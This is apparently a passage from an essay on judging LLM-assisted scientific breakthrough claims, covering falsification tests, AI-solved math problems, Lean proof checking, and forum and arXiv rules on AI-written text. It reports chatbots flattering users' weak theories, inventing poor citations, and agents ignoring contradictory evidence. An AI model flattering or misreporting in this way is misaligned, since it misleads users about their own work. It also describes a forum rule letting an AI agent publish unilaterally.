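Readers who tried the prompt in 2025 got mixed results. One submitted their own essay, which argued that ageing is largely a defence against cancer and which they called "crank-flavored". Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. GPT-5 rated its validity moderate to high and its novelty moderate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it seven out of ten for validity and two for novelty, which was closest to the reader's own opinion. The ratings depended on the model, and eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini. Another commenter submitted about 200 kilobytes of what they called "AI slop", which GPT-5 Pro ranked above several well-known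 essays. The text was judged to be crank work only under a different prompt, which asked for cranks' spam to be filtered out.

These trials are too few to give an error rate, but they show that chatbots lean towards approval even with this prompt. A rejection should therefore lower an author's confidence by more than an approval raises it.

### Trying to prove the idea wrong

An idea that passes goes on to the second step, which eggsyntax considers more important. The author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis and designs an experiment that would expose it if it were false. Before collecting any data, they preregister the prediction and the planned analysis by putting both on public record. Then they run the experiment. The most useful predictions are ones that rival theories don't make. If the experiment would cost too much, the author should narrow the hypothesis until they can afford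 to test it.

In the third step, the author publishes the shortest and simplest account they can write. It links to the fresh-chat evaluation, so others can repeat it, and to the preregistration, raw data and analysis. One sentence explains why the result is interesting. Scientists receive more claimed breakthroughs than they can read, and eggsyntax warns that telling them at length how important this one is will make them take it less seriously.

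Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, called the second step the weakest part of the essay. He argued that much real science doesn't fit it. Some researchers make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. Others explain existing results and leave the experiments to colleagues. He feared that readers would feel threatened by a standard that seemed designed to win an argument. He would instead ask whether they know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. He granted that someone with an unpopular theory who followed eggsyntax's procedure would get a hearing from many sceptics.

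eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the step. In the rejected posts eggsyntax had read, the ideas often couldn't produce any definite prediction, and some authors had added together quantities with different units. If the essay conceded that a theory doesn't always need a falsifiable hypothesis, readers who had been fooled would assume that theirs was one of the exceptions.

One reader later described nearly that. The reader found the essay while absorbed in an LLM-assisted project, recognised the list of signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". But the project was theoretical, like early cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), and the AI had seemed only to help organise the reasoning. The reader half-decided that the warning did not apply and carried on, with a constant sense of dread. Experts did not reply, and posting the ideas publicly felt too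 risky in case they were good, so the reader decided to prepare a paper for peer review, where somebody would have to assess it.

This supports both eggsyntax's worry about exceptions and Steiner's. The reader thought there was a real risk of discouraging people with sensible ideas, and may have been right that the work was a legitimate kind of theory. The fresh-chat test would have applied either way, since it doesn't require an experiment.

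### How real discoveries change the odds

When the essays appeared, one commenter doubted that anyone could use an LLM to do meaningful new research they weren't already skilled enough to do alone. eggsyntax replied that no one could rule out real cases in advance. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes one that turned up in April 2026, in which Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro.

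The problem concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(*n* log *n*) for every number *n* in it. He conjectured that if all the numbers are very large, the highest possible score approaches one. Specialists had all started with the same standard steps, but the model instead used a formula familiar from related areas of mathematics.

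Price's result was easier to trust than a typical breakthrough claim. He had no theory of his own to defend and didn't know the problem's history. Someone else had stated the question precisely, and experts agreed that it was open. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate who saw that it might be special and alerted experts. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened the proof.

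AI mathematics has since advanced much further. In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was releasing to the public, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than fifty years. Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the prompt told the model not to give up. djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that by December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

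An OpenAI release from October gives some idea of how often a single attempt succeeds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI listed 63% of these as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted, and the typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Suppose that a user's model is equally good, and that it produces a convincing but wrong proof for 20% of the problems it fails to solve. About one convincing proof in four would then be right. The 20% is invented, but one in four is much higher than the starting estimate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier for a supposed discovery. It would justify asking an expert to check the proof, but not announcing a solution.

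These odds apply to problems that somebody has already stated precisely. We can infer little from them about a new theory of consciousness, because people may not agree on the question or have any way to recognise a correct answer.

### Finding a proof and judging an idea

A model can be excellent at finding proofs and still be a poor judge of a user's idea. It can fail at a proof many times without doing harm if something catches the errors, but there is usually no such check when a user asks whether their theory is important.

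LLMs are imperfect checkers even in mathematics. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) describes how Price and Barreto feed a proposed solution back to ChatGPT, which looks for errors and tries again until it responds that the proof looks correct. This can help, but he reports that LLMs still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) draws on two case studies and reports that agents have made progress on tasks with easily verified answers but are weak at open-ended work.

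Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a study that found a related fault in AI agents doing chemistry research. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks, and successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. The study dates from April 2026 and didn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it may well understate what the best current systems can do. None of these studies measured how well a model judges a stranger's theory in a fresh chat, so eggsyntax's precautions about authorship and memory still apply, even though the models recommended in 2025 are long out of date.

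### What a machine-checked proof settles

In a footnote, eggsyntax exempted pure mathematics from the second step and declined to suggest a substitute. Lean, a proof-checking program like Coq, is now a good one. Someone translates the theorem and its proof into Lean's formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they sound. Barreto had the primitive-sets proof translated and certified automatically.

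That was unusual at the time. Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that people could express only a limited range of mathematics in Lean, and that only one of the solutions submitted to February's ten-problem challenge had a Lean check. By October, 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean check. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to translate proofs into formal language was changing mathematics.

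A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author thinks. The person who claimed to have separated P from NP had a machine-checked theorem with the right name, but it stated only "True". Leech and colleagues wrote days after OpenAI's release, when nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs from the whole collection and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

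Comparing statements takes far less work than checking proofs. One of OpenAI's results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so a trick would be hard to hide. An amateur with a Lean proof can ask a specialist to read a few lines instead of a manuscript. They should also have Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on, because an author can add the hard part of the proof as an axiom.

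For a theory of physics, Lean can check the derivation but not whether the premises describe the world, so the author still needs the experiment in eggsyntax's second step. Lean also can't show that the result matters. A commenter on eggsyntax's essay complained that the essay tested whether an idea was valid and new, but not whether it solved a problem that any field considered important. eggsyntax left importance out as too subjective, but the plausible machine-learning posts that reached LessWrong in 2026 usually lacked it.

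## Rules on AI-written submissions at LessWrong and elsewhere

A chatbot can write a long, polished theory in minutes, and an expert may need hours to check whether it is sound. Before chatbots, an essay usually took much longer to write than to read, so a long, careful essay was some evidence that its author thought the idea worth the effort. Moderators can no longer assume this, and they have had to decide how much time to spend on text that may have taken its author very little work.

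habryka, a LessWrong administrator, described the routine while arguing with a user who wanted to publish AI-drafted prose. The site was getting about a dozen posts a day that AI had obviously written, and the moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them. That comes to between 25 and 75 seconds per post. habryka linked to twelve from the previous twelve hours and invited the user to take a look. If a fair assessment took two hours, a dozen posts a day would keep three people busy full time. In about a minute, a moderator can hardly evaluate an idea at all, and will presumably reject a sound one now and then.

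### What LessWrong allows

LessWrong's moderators published their first general rules on AI writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, in March 2025. Established users could use an LLM as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value to what it produced and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They had to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers, who would have included most people with a breakthrough or awakening claim, could not use any AI text.

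The policy also covers AI agents, programs that can do tasks such as writing and submitting a post on their own. An agent normally needs a human collaborator who puts substantial thought into the text and vouches for it. However, an agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The moderators thought the exception was more likely to apply to an AI that exists in only one copy or that the public doesn't know about. The messages from Claude that users tried to pass on in 2026 fit the exception badly, because Claude is a public product with many copies running.

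In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of these rules. The moderators admitted that their ban on the style of an AI assistant had in practice been a ban on LLM text, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. The new rules define "LLM output" as anything an LLM wrote, even if a person later edited it, and anything a person wrote that an LLM substantially revised. They allow light editing by an LLM, and they allow people to write about facts or arguments they found with an LLM's help, as long as they don't borrow its phrasing. According to habryka, changing a few scattered sentences counts as light editing, while rewriting several in a row counts as substantial revision.

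Authors must put LLM output in a labelled block that names the model. The site runs the rest of the post through an AI-text detector (software such as Pangram that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote) and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. Before March 2026 it did this only to new users, but it now treats established users in much the same way, and the moderators have also lowered the threshold. The moderators warned that they would probably not approve a newcomer's first submission if it was mostly LLM output, even in a labelled block.

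In August 2026 the 2025 policy page still linked to the March rules as the latest, with the clause on AI agents unchanged. One defender of the new rules called them almost strictly more permissive than the old ones. That is a fair description of the written rules, but in practice they are stricter for established users who had ignored the old ones without consequence.

### Why it matters who wrote the words

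*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the essay by LessWrong user TsviBT behind much of the 2026 policy, argues that how a text came to be written matters, even when two people publish identical texts. Readers can't check most of what they read, so they take a sentence as evidence of what its author believes. They also assume that the author had good reason to believe it and will answer questions about it. Over time they learn whom to trust on which subjects.

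Readers also want to trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David decides that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, David has only one source.

Text from an LLM undermines these habits. The moderators gave the example of a reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim, and learns that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident at all. Their case rested on the words coming from someone other than the named author, whether or not LLMs have minds. TsviBT likewise wrote that an LLM's text would not be the user's testimony even if the LLM had a mind.

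People who submit breakthrough claims are usually sincere, but their confidence comes largely from the chatbot, so their conviction and the chatbot's approval are not independent evidence. They may also be unable to explain a step that the chatbot supplied, which leaves a reader's questions about it unanswered.

Raemon agreed with the policy for a partly different reason. Raemon worried less that LLM text would misstate the author's beliefs than that it would break an implicit promise that each statement is interesting and belongs in the wider conversation. An LLM can fill a page with sentences that the author would defend if asked but would never have thought worth writing. Raemon guessed that more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake to give an LLM a significant part in their writing. Raemon also wanted the labelled blocks to look more like quotations. Readers'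 votes had already given scores of around 20 to posts that Raemon considered obvious LLM slop.

JustisMills, who wrote the earlier essay on awakened chatbots, advised authors directly in *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* (2026). Clear prose used to suggest clear thought, because people who wrote about something they didn't understand produced a mess until they sorted out the idea. But Claude will write clear prose about a vague idea. If the author asks for citations when no good ones exist, it will find poor ones and link to them confidently. If the author asks it to find holes in a muddled argument, it will invent some, and the author will add caveats to address them. The finished essay then has sources and caveats but no considered thought.

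He had recently been tempted himself, when he asked Claude to rewrite the abstract of an academic paper and the result looked good. He wrote his own version from scratch anyway, and while doing so noticed that Claude's included unnecessary material and emphasised minor points. He then showed Claude his version and accepted one of its two criticisms.

### Objections from people who write with LLMs

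Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He thought the new rules would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as LLM output, and he expected readers to see the label as a reason to skip the text. He suggested letting authors declare instead that they stood by a piece as fully as if they had written every word.

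A moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true. Every day, new users included such declarations in posts that were substantially slop, and some highly rated users made the same mistake less often. The moderators still agreed that Nanda's own posts were fine. They hadn't been thinking of dictation when they wrote the policy, and his posts scored zero on their detector. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy with a rule that covered text "written or dictated by a human", and was told that this seemed reasonable.

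This was a sensible result for Nanda, but it showed that the moderators apply a looser rule than the one they wrote. They rely on the detector's score and on whether the text sounds to them like an LLM's. An author in Nanda's position can ask them for permission before publishing, but a newcomer is less likely to know this and has no record of good posts to support the request.

One scientist raised a different complaint in a comment on JustisMills's essay, saying that most people who write scientific papers are not native English speakers. The scientist said an LLM lets them write almost as fast as in their own language, without having to beg a colleague to correct their English for free. The scientist added that journals won't accept broken English and that it makes an author seem less intelligent.

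LessWrong's rules allow an LLM to correct grammar, and its readers may be more forgiving than a journal. JustisMills stops reading LLM prose much sooner than prose with typos or broken English, and TsviBT wants to read people who are struggling to express something, even when what they write is literally wrong. The objection still applies to authors whose English is too weak for light editing. If an LLM translates or rewrites their whole essay, they probably have to put all of it in a labelled block, which many readers will skip.

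The most basic complaint is that the rule should depend on how good a text is, not where it came from. The user who argued with habryka had written the facts and structure by hand before an LLM improved the prose, and didn't see how this made the post any worse. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern suggested a rule closer to this view, under which people could post AI-written text if a human had first improved it. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak and Claude, 2026) also defends a form of the practice JustisMills rejects.

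habryka's answer was that any softer rule would either bring about a quick collapse of the site or force drastic changes to how it handles votes and attention. Judging quality means reading, and the moderators don't have the hours. As a practical argument this is strong, but it concedes that the origin of a text is a stand-in for its quality, and the value of the stand-in depends on how often LLM text is bad. Raemon expected to reconsider once LLM writing improved.

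One commenter suspected that JustisMills could never find out whether LLMs already wrote well, because readers count bad prose against LLMs when they recognise it as an LLM's, but give LLMs no credit for prose they enjoy without recognising its source. The commenter had two chatbots look for blind tests. The chatbots reported that most readers were no better than chance at recognising LLM text and that experienced LLM users were somewhat better, mostly in studies of models from 2023 and 2024. A chatbot's survey is weak evidence, but the commenter's argument doesn't depend on it.

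JustisMills conceded that many people might use LLMs so skilfully that he never notices. He compared his advice to telling people not to go cave diving. The few experts can ignore it, but if he made an exception for them, amateurs would assume it applied to them too.

### What a detector misses

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or an AI wrote the prose, not whether the theory is true. Someone who spends three weeks developing a false theory with a chatbot and then writes it up in their own words should pass. LessWrong's rules expressly allow arguments developed with an LLM, and the two warning essays tell authors to do the writing themselves. Writing without help may lead some of them to notice the gap in their reasoning. The rest will submit false theories that the detector can't catch, though the submissions will probably be shorter and their authors should be better able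 to answer questions about them.

LessWrong's moderators featured an essay on solar storms that drew on LLM-assisted research, and one of them at first defended the choice against critics. Another user then showed the essay to an expert, who said that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". The moderator tentatively agreed that the essay had too many errors, but still thought its main thesis was fine. One reader commented that they cared much more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than whether it had written the sentences.

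Detectors also misclassify human writing as AI-generated. A newcomer to LessWrong reported that two other detectors had rated three papers written without AI as 55% to 70% likely to be AI-generated. The newcomer added that vendors often advertise error rates below 1%, while independent studies often find much higher ones, sometimes above 10%. LessWrong's announcement did not give an error rate for its own system. Suppose 30 new users submit something each day and 12 of them write it themselves. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would reject one of the 12 about every eight days, and one that wrongly flags 10% would reject more than one a day.

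### Labels and other forum rules

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, publishes AI text and tells readers about it. It first asked authors to disclose substantial AI writing at the top of a post. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had substantially edited it.

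In July 2026 the forum stopped relying on authors and began automatically labelling posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, based on their Pangram score. Posts with low scores get no label, and the moderators set the bands so that this would include some posts with a little AI writing. They said Pangram had been remarkably accurate in their own use but gave no figures. Authors can see the label while drafting and appeal against it later. The moderators can also take poor posts off the front page.

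Labels save the moderators work but leave readers to sort through the posts. One daily reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long AI-written pieces by new users, and wanted the forum to delete those that Pangram had flagged so that newcomers worth reading would be easier to find. Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, answered that their choice was often between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it, and that such proposals made them feel alienated from the community. A third argued that people with mistaken theories need to hear why they are wrong, because a bare rejection leaves them stuck. The moderators of a busy forum can't do this for everyone, but they can point authors to essays such as those by JustisMills and eggsyntax.

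Science Forums, a discussion site with many amateur physicists, has a rule that deals more directly with breakthrough claims. Eise quotes it in *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*. Members must mark AI-generated content, and the site treats unmarked AI text as plagiarism. Members may discuss AI-generated content only in the speculations section and can't use it to support an argument, so a chatbot's approval doesn't count as support even in a post a person wrote. Eise wanted to go further and forbid members to cite any LLM in support of a theory, though they could still use one to find sources and link to those.

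### arXiv's cap

Preprint servers, where researchers publish papers before peer review, have the same shortage of reviewers on a much larger scale. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI in November 2025. Its director wrote that the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026).

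arXiv, the largest such server, has concentrated on careless work and on volume. In July 2026 it clarified that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains indisputable signs of unchecked LLM output. CERN Courier (2026) gave as examples references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Rejected papers count towards the two.

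Monthly submissions doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month, more than one for every five papers.

These are not counts of breakthrough claims. Much of the growth seems to come from working researchers writing more papers each, since Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author. arXiv also requires new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, which keeps many outsiders away. In a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 闻乐 (2026) relayed arXiv's complaints about thin papers and "salami papers", which split one study into several. People write such papers to advance their careers.

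Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. The cap may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But it affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month, so it does not restrict someone with a single theory of everything. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it also applies only to the submitter, so members of a large collaboration can take turns.

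Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv's cap lets the time of its volunteer moderators determine how much science enters the record each month. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a scientist can now go from question to result in days. Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. The cap does limit careful, productive scientists as much as careless ones, but it doesn't require anyone to guess whether AI wrote a paper.

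### When readers fall back on credentials

Readers who can't tell from a paper whether AI wrote it may look at the author's background instead. In June 2026 a physics journal published a paper on general relativity by Brandon Yates, a self-taught amateur who composes music for an animated series. The next day, a physicist wrote to the journal that Yates appeared to have no formal scientific education and that the paper was so technical that this strongly suggested AI had generated it. The complaint, quoted in Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics*, identifies no error in the work.

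Yates said he had used AI for academic phrasing, typesetting and help with a program that checked the results, but that the mathematics did not depend on AI. The journal found no evidence of improper use but said it couldn't be certain, and one of its editors called Yates's lack of background "clearly suspicious". Eric Poisson, the physicist whose lectures had inspired the paper, saw no sign of major AI involvement. He described the work as a straightforward, unobjectionable exercise that was neither new nor especially interesting.

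A commenter on the article suggested that Yates could settle the matter by giving a talk and taking questions from specialists. An academic in a similar field replied that nobody would invite him, because they don't have the time.
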